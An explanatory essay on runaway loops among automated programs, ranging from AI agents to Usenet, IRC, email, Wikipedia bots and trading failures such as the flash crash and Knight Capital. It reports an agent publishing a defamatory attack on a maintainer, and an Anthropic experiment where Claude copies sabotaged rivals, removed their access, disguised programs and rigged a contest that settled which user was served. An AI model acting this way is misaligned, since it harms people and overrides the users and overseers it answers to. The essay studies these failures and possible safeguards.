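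However, most of the parts needed for a loop were in place. The agent had scheduled jobs that checked GitHub for mentions of it, so it would see any reply from the maintainers. In its second post, it listed next steps, which began with watching whether Shambaugh responded or "doubles down" and included possibly appealing to other maintainers if the "gatekeeping" continued. If Shambaugh had attacked it in return, the agent might well have treated that as a reason to attack again.

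Either the calm replies or an instruction from the agent's owner could have prompted the apology. The owner told the agent to act more professionally after it reported negative reactions to the post. The Register also cautions that the owner might have written the apology. The calm replies therefore may not have ended the conflict as they would in the calculation where one side responds with half the severity it receives.

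The owner later came forward anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that they called the project a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the owner denies ordering the attack or reading it in advance. They supervised the agent very little, and when it told them about a comment on one of its proposals, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". They didn't explain why they left it running for six days after the attack.

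Shambaugh estimates a 75% probability that the agent acted without direction, 20% that its owner ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. Much of his case rests on the agent's activity, which he reconstructed from GitHub records. The agent worked day and night for 59 hours, published the attack eight hours in, and wrote its long posts faster than a person could. This is good evidence that software wrote and uploaded the text, but much weaker evidence about the owner's role, because a one-line instruction sent privately to the agent would not show up on GitHub.

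The agent's personality file, which OpenClaw adds to the model's context, may explain the tone. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and, under the heading "Don't stand down", advised it to push back against people or AIs that tried to intimidate it. Another instruction was not to be an asshole. No instruction called for an attack, but Shambaugh told WTOP that the agent seems to have taken its instructions as permission to go through anyone who got in its way.

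The agent could have been in a slower loop, in which its own edits to this file made it more combative and the resulting arguments prompted further edits. OpenClaw's standard version includes an instruction to have opinions, which in this file was an instruction to have strong opinions. The standard version also encourages the agent to edit the file, and the owner didn't know when "Don't stand down" had appeared. But some lines contain spelling mistakes that suggest a human author, so the owner may have written the combative parts from the start. Earlier versions of the file would help show who wrote them.

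Whichever it was, a limit on repeated messages would not have prevented the attack, because the first post did the harm. The owner could have let the agent keep proposing code unsupervised and required approval only for posts about named people.

### Three agents and one server

The clearest evidence of agents driving each other to escalate comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026). Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in real use and wanted to study it under controlled conditions. Three copies of the same Claude model each had their own virtual machine and worked on a program that ran on a fourth. Each copy had to rewrite the program in a different language, such as Rust or TypeScript, and at the start none of them knew that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model.

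The three jobs were incompatible because an agent that put its own version into service would displace another's. The first collision was therefore an accident, but the agents quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They began protecting their own work and sabotaging their rivals'. After that, an agent that investigated why its program had stopped would find real evidence of an opponent, so it could justify a stronger response even if it understood the situation accurately.

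The agents took away each other's access, ran programs that repeatedly shut down competing work, and disguised their own programs to protect them. The shutdown programs could continue the fight without a model making further decisions, much like the two background programs that Ash left running. Anthropic calls this pattern a conflict loop.

Anthropic saw this behaviour in every model it tested, but doesn't report what share of the runs included a fight. It reports the outcomes in four categories. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a solution. The rest were still unsettled after four hours.

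The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

The number of truces overstates how peaceful the Mythos models were, because in some runs one agent won by force before restoring the others' access and agreeing to a truce. An agent can undo a lockout on a test server, but it can't take back an email it has sent. More capable models could take forceful action sooner, and Anthropic concludes that greater skill at carrying out tasks doesn't bring better cooperation.

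Recognising the loop did not always make an agent calmer, and the prospect of an endless loop can become a reason to use force. In one run, Mythos Preview considered taking away the others' access. It noted that this might harm real colleagues, but weighed that against an endless fight that would make the service unusable.

The truces usually began when an agent worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. The agents left each other explanations and apologies in shared files or the notes attached to code changes. They then removed their sabotage and asked for a person to decide. This stops the escalation because the agents no longer have a reason to answer each other's actions with stronger ones.

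A truce between agents may still be a poor result for their users. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents ended the fight by holding a contest to see whose version performed best. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. After losing, the other two abandoned the jobs their users had given them. The agents had therefore decided among themselves which user would get what they had asked for.

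Using three copies of one model may also have affected the results. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch, a separate line of work on the code. Copies that behave so similarly could all misread a collision the same way and escalate together. They might also agree on a truce more easily, because each would propose terms that the others were likely to accept. A mixture of models from different companies could do better or worse.

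Agents can also escalate by repeating the same action more often. Anthropic had agents share a job queue with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate. The agents flooded the queue with programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,500 requests for each success. When one agent asks more often, it leaves less room for the others, which gives them a reason to ask more often too. The agents were competing in much the same way as the three on the server, but a duplicate check would have easily caught these repeated requests.

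The server experiment compared models but tested no remedies, so an owner can't learn from it how to reduce conflict between agents running the model they already have. The comparison also can't show which difference in the models' training mattered. Anthropic suspects that the better models more often considered how the other agents would react, and that agents also need the judgement to stop and defer to a person when instructions conflict.

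Simple changes to the set-up would also be worth testing, such as telling the agents at the start that others are working on the same server, giving them no permission to remove anyone's access, or instructing them to contact a person if their finished work disappears. The three jobs would still be incompatible, but someone comparing the instructions beforehand could have seen that only one version would end up in service.

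## Older bots on Usenet, email, chat and Wikipedia, and the rules that restrained them

Programs that post automatically caused loops long before anyone connected a language model to a chat account. The people running the older networks wrote rules to prevent these loops, and most of the rules break the loop at one particular step between a message and the next automatic reply. Some rules work even if only one program follows them, but others work only if everyone does, which is a serious weakness when the other program belongs to a stranger.

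### ARMM

Usenet was a worldwide system of discussion groups, called newsgroups, whose servers copied posts to one another. Servers also exchanged control messages, such as cancel messages, which were requests to delete earlier posts. In 1993, Richard Depew objected to anonymous posts in newsgroups that hadn't invited them. He wrote a program called Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation (ARMM) to find and cancel such posts.

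Depew warned the people this would affect by emailing each recent anonymous poster in the science newsgroups a note explaining what might happen that weekend. *Re: warning to "sci" anonymous posters* (1993), a message in an archive of the Cypherpunks mailing list, quotes the note.

He took less care over how the program would react to its own messages. According to *ARMM*, an entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, the part that recognised anonymous posts also responded to ARMM's own control messages. On the night of 30 March 1993, the program sent more than 200 messages to news.admin.policy, the newsgroup where people were debating its use. Another edition of the entry gives the date as 31 March. The entry is partly humorous, so the count is best treated as approximate. Its account of the mechanism is more credible, because a reader's reply from 31 March has the program's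 name twice in its subject line.

Each message added text to the previous message's subject, ID and other headers, so the messages kept getting longer. If every step added 40 characters, the 200th message would have 8,000 extra characters, and all 200 together would have about 800,000. The flood crashed at least one mail system and annoyed people who paid for their Usenet connection by usage.

A check for duplicates would have missed the loop, since no two messages had the same ID or subject. But the growing subject line was a record of the loop. If ARMM had refused to respond to any post that already contained its name five times, the chain would have ended after a few messages. Email servers use much the same method to catch mail loops.

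### Notices on IRC

Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a text chat system, has two commands for sending text to a person or a channel. PRIVMSG sends an ordinary message, and NOTICE sends one that no program may answer automatically. Oikarinen and Reed (1993) explain in *Internet Relay Chat Protocol* that this rule is meant to prevent loops. They expected NOTICE to be used mainly by automatic clients, including clients controlled by "an AI". Kalt (2000) repeated the rule in *Internet Relay Chat*, stating that programs "MUST NEVER" reply automatically to a NOTICE.

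A bot that follows the rule sends its automatic replies as notices and doesn't answer notices from other programs. One bot following the rule isn't enough to stop a loop. If bot A follows it and bot B ignores both parts of it, A answers B with a notice, B answers the notice with an ordinary message, and A answers that message. The loop stops only if one bot sends notices and the other doesn't answer them.

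The ban on automatic replies to notices applies to servers too, so they may not even return an error message in response to one. When an IRC server passes another server's report of a serious error to its operators, it should wrap the report in a notice to indicate that the client didn't cause the error, which also means that programs may not answer the report automatically. The OpenClaw agents that triggered each other with login errors in a Slack channel had no such protection.

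For clients that ignore the convention, Oikarinen and Reed describe a throttle built into the server. The server keeps a timer for each client and moves it two seconds ahead for every message it processes. Once the timer is ten seconds ahead of the clock, further messages have to wait. A client can therefore send five messages at once, and after that one every two seconds. This works whatever the client does, and recipients don't each need their own protection. But two bots at the limit could still exchange 3,600 messages an hour, and the throttle wouldn't affect a slow pair like Ash and Flux at all.

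### Automatic email replies

The simplest loop can occur between two out-of-office programs. Suppose Anna emails Ben just before she leaves on holiday, and Ben is already away. His program replies that he is out, hers replies that she is out, and the two keep answering each other until Anna or Ben comes back. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004) sets out several rules that each break this exchange at a different point.

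One rule uses a header called Auto-Submitted, a line that mail programs normally hide from readers. A scheduled job should set it to "auto-generated", and a program that answers mail should set it to "auto-replied". Programs should not reply to a message if this header has any value other than "no". Like the IRC notice, the header has no effect if the receiving program ignores it.

Another rule concerns the return address, which is separate from the "From" line that people read and is where servers send reports of failed delivery. Moore allows automatic replies to leave this address empty and forbids programs to send a response to an empty address. If Ben's program leaves it empty, Anna's program will stop even if it doesn't recognize Auto-Submitted, as long as it replies to the return address. If it replies to the "From" address instead, the loop continues. Moore advises out-of-office programs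 against using the "From" address.

A limit on replies to each sender is the rule that works best when the other program is badly written. An out-of-office program should not send the same response to the same person more than once in several days, and the recommended default is seven days. Suppose Ben's program answers a message from Anna, and her program automatically answers that reply. Ben's program does not respond again, so the exchange ends after two automatic messages, even though only his program followed the rule.

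The exchange ends because Ben's program skips the reply without saving it for later, and Anna's program writes only when something arrives. The IRC throttle only delays excess messages, so the conversation resumes as soon as the timer allows. If five out-of-office programs each reply to each of the others at most once a week, they can send no more than 20 replies a week in total. With 100 programs, the maximum is 9,900, so a limit for each sender may need to be combined with a limit on total replies.

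Mailing lists are more dangerous because a single reply can reach many programs. If a list has 50 members who are all away, and their programs all reply to the whole list, each reply triggers 49 more, a loop gain of 49. Programmers call this "sorcerer's apprentice mode". Moore recommends that an automatic response go to only one recipient, and warns against using the "Reply-To" address, which may belong to a list. These two rules reduce the gain to 1 at most, which makes any remaining loop much easier to stop with the other rules.

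These recommendations cover only email, and Moore explicitly excludes text messages, instant messaging and Usenet. He also notes that email addresses are easy to forge, so his rules can reduce the damage from a deliberate attack but can't prevent it.

### Counting relays

Mail can circulate without anybody replying, as when Anna's work account forwards everything to her home account and the home account forwards everything back. Each server that handles a message adds a line beginning with "Received:". Klensin (2008), in *SMTP*, recommends that servers that count these lines to detect loops reject a message only at a high number, normally at least 100. Few genuine messages pass through nearly that many servers. A low threshold would save a little traffic but risk losing real mail.

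A single server that counts the lines can stop a mail loop, provided the other servers don't remove them. If both of Anna's servers add a line each time, the one that counts will reject the message after about 50 round trips, or 100 if only one adds lines. Klensin calls the method effective but rarely optimal, and requires every server to have some way of stopping simple loops.

Stopping one loop could easily start another, because a server that accepts a message but fails to deliver it has to notify the sender, and that notice might also fail and cause a second one. Klensin therefore requires failure notices to have an empty return address and forbids servers to send a notice to an empty address. A failed notice then produces at most an entry in a private log.

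Relay counts don't stop the two out-of-office programs from replying to each other, because each reply is a new message whose count starts at zero. A limit on an agent's turns fails in the same way if every incoming message starts a new run.

### Reverts on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's bots can get into a loop without messaging each other, because they edit the same pages. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova et al., 2016) examined ten years of edits and counted reverts, which undo another editor's changes. On average, a bot reverted other bots far more often than a person reverted other people, and the averages differed between language editions.

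The average number of reverts per account is hard to interpret, though, because bots make so many edits. A bot that makes 100,000 edits and reverts another bot in one of every 1,000 will have 100 reverts. A person who reverts someone in three of 100 edits will have far fewer reverts, but is 30 times as likely to revert someone in any given edit.

The bots with the most reverts included Xqbot, EmausBot, SieBot and VolkovBot, which all maintained the links between an article and its counterparts in other languages. Two such bots can easily conflict. If the German edition has two articles on a subject that the English edition covers in one, one bot may link the English article to the first and another may link it to the second. Each bot will then replace the other's link whenever it next visits the page. At a few edits a month, this could go on for a very long time without triggering any limit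 on editing speed.

Early in 2013, many language editions began to take these links from Wikidata, a shared database, instead of keeping separate copies of the same information. This left much less for the bots' edits to conflict over, without anyone having to make the bots slower or more polite. Tsvetkova and colleagues believe the conflict they observed has since ended.

As part of the move, a bot called Addbot removed the old links from English articles, reverting 146,614 contributions by other bots. The new database had made these links unnecessary, and Adam Shoreland had proposed the task to the English edition's Bot Approvals Group on 14 February 2013, as the edition's bot policy required. Geiger and Halfaker (2018), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, first present the reverts as evidence of bots out of control, then give this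 explanation. They repeated and extended the earlier count, and regard most reverts between bots as routine maintenance of this sort.

Addbot's clean-up came after the years of growing bot activity that Tsvetkova and colleagues studied, so it doesn't explain the earlier results. The link bots may really have been fighting during those years. But the total number of reverts can be badly misleading, because two bots that undo each other 20 times on a single article add only 20 reverts, too few to notice next to Addbot's.

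A more useful check is whether the reverted edit comes back. If Addbot removes a link and no bot restores it, the chain ends after one step, however many other pages Addbot visits. In the gemini-cli label loop, by contrast, the same label kept returning to the same bug report. An investigator also needs to know what each bot was supposed to do, because Addbot's edits could look like vandalism without the public proposal that explains them.

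### How Wikipedia approves and stops bots

Depew could start ARMM without anyone's approval, but a bot operator on English Wikipedia first has to describe the task and get it approved. The bot normally goes through a trial, making a limited number of edits that people inspect. Such a trial would have revealed ARMM's fault almost at once. It might miss a conflict between two link bots, though, if the second bot didn't reach the page until weeks later.

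Wikipedia also expects bots to limit how fast they edit. At one edit every ten seconds, for example, Addbot's 146,614 reverts would take 17 days, so people could notice a mistake before the bot had changed most of the pages. Two bots could still keep reverting each other at this speed, but they would do less damage before somebody stepped in.

Many Wikipedia bots have a stop button that editors can use without finding the owner. The button works only if the bot's program checks it. Blocking the bot's account stops its edits even if the program keeps running, because Wikipedia's own software rejects them.

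IRC's equivalent of a block was less dependable. An operator could disconnect a client with the KILL command, but Oikarinen and Reed admit that this was practically useless against clients that reconnected automatically. Kalt later recommended that servers also make the client's nickname unavailable for a while, to avoid what he calls "KILL loops", in which a client returns as often as an operator removes it. An agent with a scheduler poses the same problem, because ending its current run achieves little if the next heartbeat starts another.

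### Wikipedia's rules for AI

English Wikipedia's recent rules on language models are mostly about text. According to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Wiki Education's review of what it learned in 2025, the site already barred generative AI from articles' discussion pages and had a guideline against using language models to write new articles. Volunteers adopted a stricter policy on 20 March 2026. It prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with some exceptions, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) describes one exception, which lets editors ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and adopt some after checking them, provided the model adds no content of its own.

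The policy will be difficult to enforce. It sets no specific penalties, and under it editors should not rely on writing style alone to decide whether a model wrote something (SiliconANGLE, 2026). An agent that only repaired links or undid other accounts' edits would write hardly any article text, but its owner would still need approval under the older bot rules.

Those older rules had already proved useful against an agent called TomWikiAssist. Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text* reports that editors identified the account as an unapproved bot and blocked it indefinitely. They didn't have to prove that a model wrote any particular sentence, or wait for the agent to loop. Bryan Jacobs, a technology executive, confirmed that he ran it.

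After the block, the agent published protests on a blog and on Moltbook, much as MJ Rathbun had turned to its blog after a maintainer refused its code. Jacobs said he might have suggested that the agent write about the episode, so the posts aren't clear evidence that it escalated by itself. The agent also wrote that an editor had tried and failed to stop it with a phrase meant to make Anthropic's Claude models refuse to continue. Whether such a phrase works depends on which model the agent uses and how its software passes on the text, while the block didn't depend on either.

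### Which rules would work for agents

Conventions such as the IRC notice assume that a program will always follow a rule written into its code. An agent's owner may be tempted to put the rule in the agent's instructions instead, where it is only one of many pieces of text that affect the model's output. The software may drop the rule when summarising a long conversation, or another instruction may contradict it. A researcher had told Ash and Flux to answer every message, which would have conflicted with a label that meant "do not reply".

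The rule is much more reliable if the surrounding software applies it, by labelling everything the agent sends and discarding labelled messages before they reach the model. But this would prevent agents from working together. An email program rarely needs to answer an out-of-office notice, whereas an agent negotiating a hotel price has to answer many messages from another agent.

A count like the one mail servers keep would allow such conversations. Each agent's software could include in every message the number of automatic replies since a person last wrote, and stop replying when that number reaches a fixed maximum. The IRC rule amounts to a maximum of one. The negotiations Shekkizhar and colleagues studied averaged fewer than ten turns, so a maximum of 30 would probably have let nearly all of them finish, while ending an otherwise endless exchange after 30 messages.

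The other agent has to pass the count along, just as other servers have to keep the "Received:" lines. An owner who doesn't trust the other agent to do this can keep the count locally, but then the owner's software must distinguish people's messages from agents' messages. It will often get this wrong when an agent uses a person's account, as Boyd's OpenClaw agent did on iMessage. If it classifies the other agent as a person, every message from that agent resets the count to zero and the limit never takes effect.

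The limit for each sender avoids this problem by treating people and programs alike, but it needs changes to work for AI agents. Moore's rule applies to sending the same response again, whereas a language model can word every reply differently, so the limit would have to cover all replies to one sender. One reply a week is also far too few for an agent that answers customers' questions. With a limit of 20 replies a day, two stuck agents could still exchange 360 messages in nine days if something restarted them every morning. Out-of-office programs don't restart this way because they only react to new mail, but an agent's scheduled job can find yesterday's unanswered message and continue the exchange.

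Wikipedia's approval process carries over less well to AI agents. Reviewers can learn a lot from a trial of a bot with fixed code, because the bot will follow the same rules next month. But an agent's behaviour can change with a new model, a longer context or an edit to instructions on someone else's server, as happened on Moltbook. Its approval would have to list the permitted actions, and the platform would have to enforce that list, because fifty good edits in a trial are little evidence of what the agent will do when someone rejects its next one.

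Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales would not let AI agents edit articles for now. In AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, he argues that AI is not trustworthy enough to edit directly, but could alert editors to news they would otherwise miss. A person would then decide whether to change the article, so two such agents couldn't undo each other's edits. An agent with a faulty record of what it had already reported could still send the same alert repeatedly.

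## The 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital: what investigators found

Few records of the GitHub label fight or Boyd's 500 messages are public. Trading failures leave much better evidence, because exchanges record the time of every trade and the accounts involved, and regulators can demand a firm's internal records. Investigators could therefore work out in detail how automatic orders got out of control in the flash crash of 2010 and at Knight Capital in 2012, both of which involved loops. A mistyped order at Citigroup in 2022 didn't involve a loop, but it tested the kinds of warnings and limits that an agent's owner might also rely on.

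### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down for the day, fell a further 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract (an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date) based on the S&P 500 share index. Liquidity is the ease with which people can trade without moving the price much. High-frequency trading means using fast programs to buy and sell in large numbers while never holding much for long.

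The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reported on the flash crash in September 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of their summary, which follows events almost minute by minute.

Traders were already nervous about the Greek debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion in the early morning. At 2:32, a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its target was to sell 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had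 combined manual trading with programs that also took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

At first, there were enough buyers, including high-frequency traders, who built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44, they sold some 2,000 of these. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the total volume, and the price fell by about 3%. This trading raised the program's target, so it sold faster, even though the market had arguably not absorbed what it had already sold.

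The fast traders then began selling mostly to each other, which the investigators compared to passing a hot potato. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price dropped another 1.7%. Standing buy orders fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28, Stop Logic, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, halted E-mini trading for five seconds. By then, small sales could move the price a long way. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange's owner, CME Group, said the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second on the sale of only 1,100 contracts. According to CME Group, the market reopened at 1,056.75 points and rose to 1,097 within three minutes.

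In a separate crisis in individual shares, many firms' trading programs paused automatically when prices moved too far. The firms then had to check whether the prices were real or the result of a data error, and many stayed out of the market or offered to trade much less. Meanwhile, falling prices triggered stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell if a price drops to a certain level. With hardly anyone left to trade with, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Unlike the exchange's pause, which had stopped both buyers and sellers, the firms' pauses removed buyers from a market that stayed open.

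That evening, the exchanges and the industry's regulator agreed to cancel the more than 20,000 trades made at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40.

### Activity mistaken for demand

The program's rule treated heavy trading as a sign that many people wanted to buy. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains that this went wrong because the first sales increased the volume, and the program responded by selling even faster.

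Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves, whatever the program does. The program starts by selling 9% of that, or 900 contracts. If long-term buyers take all of them directly, the minute's volume is 10,900, so the program sells 981 in the next minute. Its sales soon settle at 989 a minute.

Now suppose fast traders buy the 900 contracts and trade them among themselves, so each changes hands five times before it reaches a long-term buyer. This adds 4,500 to the volume, bringing it to 14,500, and the program sells 9% of that, or 1,305 contracts, in the next minute. Its sales eventually level off at 1,636 a minute, although long-term buyers want no more contracts than before.

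If each contract changes hands *m* times, every contract the program sells in one minute causes it to sell another 0.09*m* in the next. This loop gain exceeds 1 when *m* is above about 11.

| Times each contract changes hands | Loop gain | Contracts sold in the tenth minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 989 | 76 minutes |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1,636 | 47 minutes |
| 12 | 1.08 | 13,038 | 11 minutes |

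The real market was less regular, because fast traders don't pass every contract around the same number of times. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) calculates that the responses of all the traders increased the volume by 14 times the size of the 75,000-contract order. This doesn't prove that the gain was above 1, because when a program sells 9% of the volume, total volume is always about 11 times what it sells, whether or not its sales caused any of the other trading. To estimate the gain, an investigator would need to know how much of the trading would have happened without the program.

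The program could have avoided the problem by counting only the contracts that buyers kept. In those 14 seconds, the fast traders added 27,000 contracts to the volume but kept only 200. A fixed cap on sales per minute would have been cruder but easier to build. Slowing sales when the price fell would also have helped.

An agent could make the same mistake on a forum. If it is told to post more often where discussion is busy, and it counts other agents' replies as discussion, its own posts can produce the activity that makes it post more. Counting how many different people reply would be safer, provided the software can tell people from agents.

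### What the five-second pause changed

In the version of their study published in 2017, Kirilenko and colleagues explain that Stop Logic pauses trading when a series of automatic orders would otherwise push the price too far at once. For the E-mini, the limit was six points. During the pause, traders can place, change and cancel orders, but no trades go through. Trading then restarts with an auction like the one that opens each day.

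The SEC and CFTC staffs found that selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during the five-second pause. This is plausible because the fast traders could no longer pass contracts to one another, and slower buyers had a moment to notice how low the price was.

But the timing alone is weak evidence that the pause caused the recovery. Stop Logic operates only when the price is moving unusually fast, and calmer trading usually follows such moments anyway. The price had also fallen far enough to attract buyers. No one can test whether it would have recovered a few seconds later without the pause.

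The pause evidently worked without slowing the sell program. The program still tied its selling to trading volume over the previous minute, which included the frantic trading just before the halt. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, or some 2,700 a minute, and it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, at around 7,000 a minute. But there were now enough buyers, and the price rose quickly despite the faster selling.

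The five-second pause in the market gave other people time to come in and absorb the selling. A pause would do less for two agents stuck in a conversation. If nobody is watching their Discord channel, the agents will continue with the next message after five seconds of silence.

### How much of the fall did the program cause?

The program's rule is known, so higher volume almost certainly made it sell faster. People disagree about how much of the crash this explains.

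CME Group (2010) objected that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was selling. Waddell & Reed made a similar case in a statement that appears in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. It believed that it was one of about 250 firms trading during the fall and that the market normally absorbed sales of this size easily. It also said that the price had risen during its trade. This is true of the 40,000 contracts it sold after the pause but not of the 35,000 it sold before.

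Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that, according to the CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, much of the day's volume consisted of traders moving positions back and forth within seconds. Comparing the sale with total volume therefore makes it look smaller than it was, and the program's rule failed for the same reason. A better comparison is with other investors who sold and didn't buy back. Kirilenko and colleagues found that such investors sold about 83,600 contracts net during the fall, while long-term buyers bought about 49,700. The program's 35,000 contracts were about 42% of those net sales and slightly more than the difference between the two figures.

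Without the selling program, lasting sales and purchases would have roughly balanced if everyone else had done exactly the same. This is a good argument for giving the program a large share of the blame, but other people would have acted differently without it, and the argument applies equally well to any other group of investors who together sold 35,000 contracts. Some traders doubted the official account for another reason. According to Euromoney, the head of one trading firm suspected that the regulators had been under pressure to reach some conclusion.

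The role of the high-frequency traders is just as disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 high-frequency trading accounts in the E-mini market. In a 2014 version of their study, they concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by selling ahead of slower traders when few buyers were left. In the 2017 version, they drew no conclusions about cause. They compared the traders' holdings with the price second by second, on the day of the crash and the three days before, and found no significant change in the relationship between the two as the price fell.

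The two versions are compatible, because traders can make a fall worse without changing their behaviour. As a group, the 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Fast traders can easily stay below such a limit by selling to other investors. If those investors stop buying, the fast traders can reduce their holdings only by selling to each other or accepting lower prices.

In 2015, US authorities accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of spoofing the E-mini market on the day of the crash and on many other days. Spoofing is a form of manipulation in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them before anyone can accept them. Large fake sell orders make it look as if many people want to sell, so other traders may lower their prices. CME Group's early review had found no evidence of improper or illegal activity, but Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016. His plea doesn't show that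 he caused the crash, since he had used similar methods on other days without causing one. His orders were at most one cause among several.

Kirilenko and colleagues also list other explanations. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same shares may have broken down, which would have kept buyers in one market from supporting the price in the other. Easley and colleagues found abnormal trading patterns hours before the crash. Nanex, a data company, argued that the large seller only offered contracts and waited for buyers, which would have put much less direct pressure on the price. But Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the seller's orders were market orders, which sell immediately at the best price available.

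Probably no single cause was enough to produce the flash crash. A large sale met a market already short of buyers, and the rule governing the sale and the fast traders' limits then made the fall worse. Outside researchers can't easily settle the question, because the account records that Kirilenko and colleagues used are confidential.

### Knight Capital's missing count

The SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, describes how a program at the firm kept filling orders that were already complete. This loop could continue without any other trader responding.

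Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. A function in this program, called Power Peg, counted the shares bought or sold so far and stopped when an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, it moved the count to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

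In July 2012, Knight set out to install code for a new trading service on eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When the service started on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the setting activated Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

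The program received 212 customer orders this way and made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others by mistake. It lost over $460 million.

Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete but didn't pass this on to the program sending them. OpenClaw's reported replay of a finished task was a similar fault. Knight could have caught the error by comparing the orders leaving the program with those entering it. If a customer orders 1,000 shares, a separate check can block the program from buying any more, and that check needs no information about Power Peg.

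Knight's failure was a slightly different kind of loop from the flash crash. The program repeated the same step because each trade left its information unchanged, not because one trade prompted someone to make the next. An agent can get stuck in much the same way if the software reports every success as a failure, so that it keeps retrying. The missed server, the lack of a second check and the reused setting were ordinary mistakes that allowed the loop to start, and it continued because of the missing count.

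### Why 45 minutes passed

Knight had a warning well before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". They concerned other orders, which were meant for pre-market trading. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to find the fault afterwards.

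After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that Knight used for trades it couldn't match to an order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. The monitoring tool didn't display the limits or send alerts, so the people watching it had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures less reliable.

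Knight's technicians then looked for the cause while the program continued to trade. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Reverting a faulty update is often sensible, but here the fault was in the old code, and restoring it caused further orders to activate Power Peg on those servers as well.

Knight's main mistake was trying to diagnose the fault before disconnecting the program. If it had disconnected the program first, a wrong guess about the cause would only have delayed the repair. Because the program was still trading, every guess put the firm's money at risk. The SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting first also makes sense for an agent that is flooding a channel, since its owner can revoke its access to the account within seconds and study the logs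 afterwards.

Knight had also learned too little from an earlier accident. In October 2011, one of its trading desks continued to use test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't consider whether its other programs could send wrong orders.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under the market access rule. The rule requires firms to have controls that keep wrong or excessive orders from reaching an exchange. Knight had several controls, but they checked orders before the faulty program multiplied them.

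### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. This created an order covering 349 stocks and worth $444 billion. It was an ordinary typing error, with no feedback loop. Its lessons are about controls, which included both warnings that a trader could dismiss and limits that a trader could not override.

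The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority explains why the mistake looked right on the screen. One field was supposed to show the order's total value, but the price data it needed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale.

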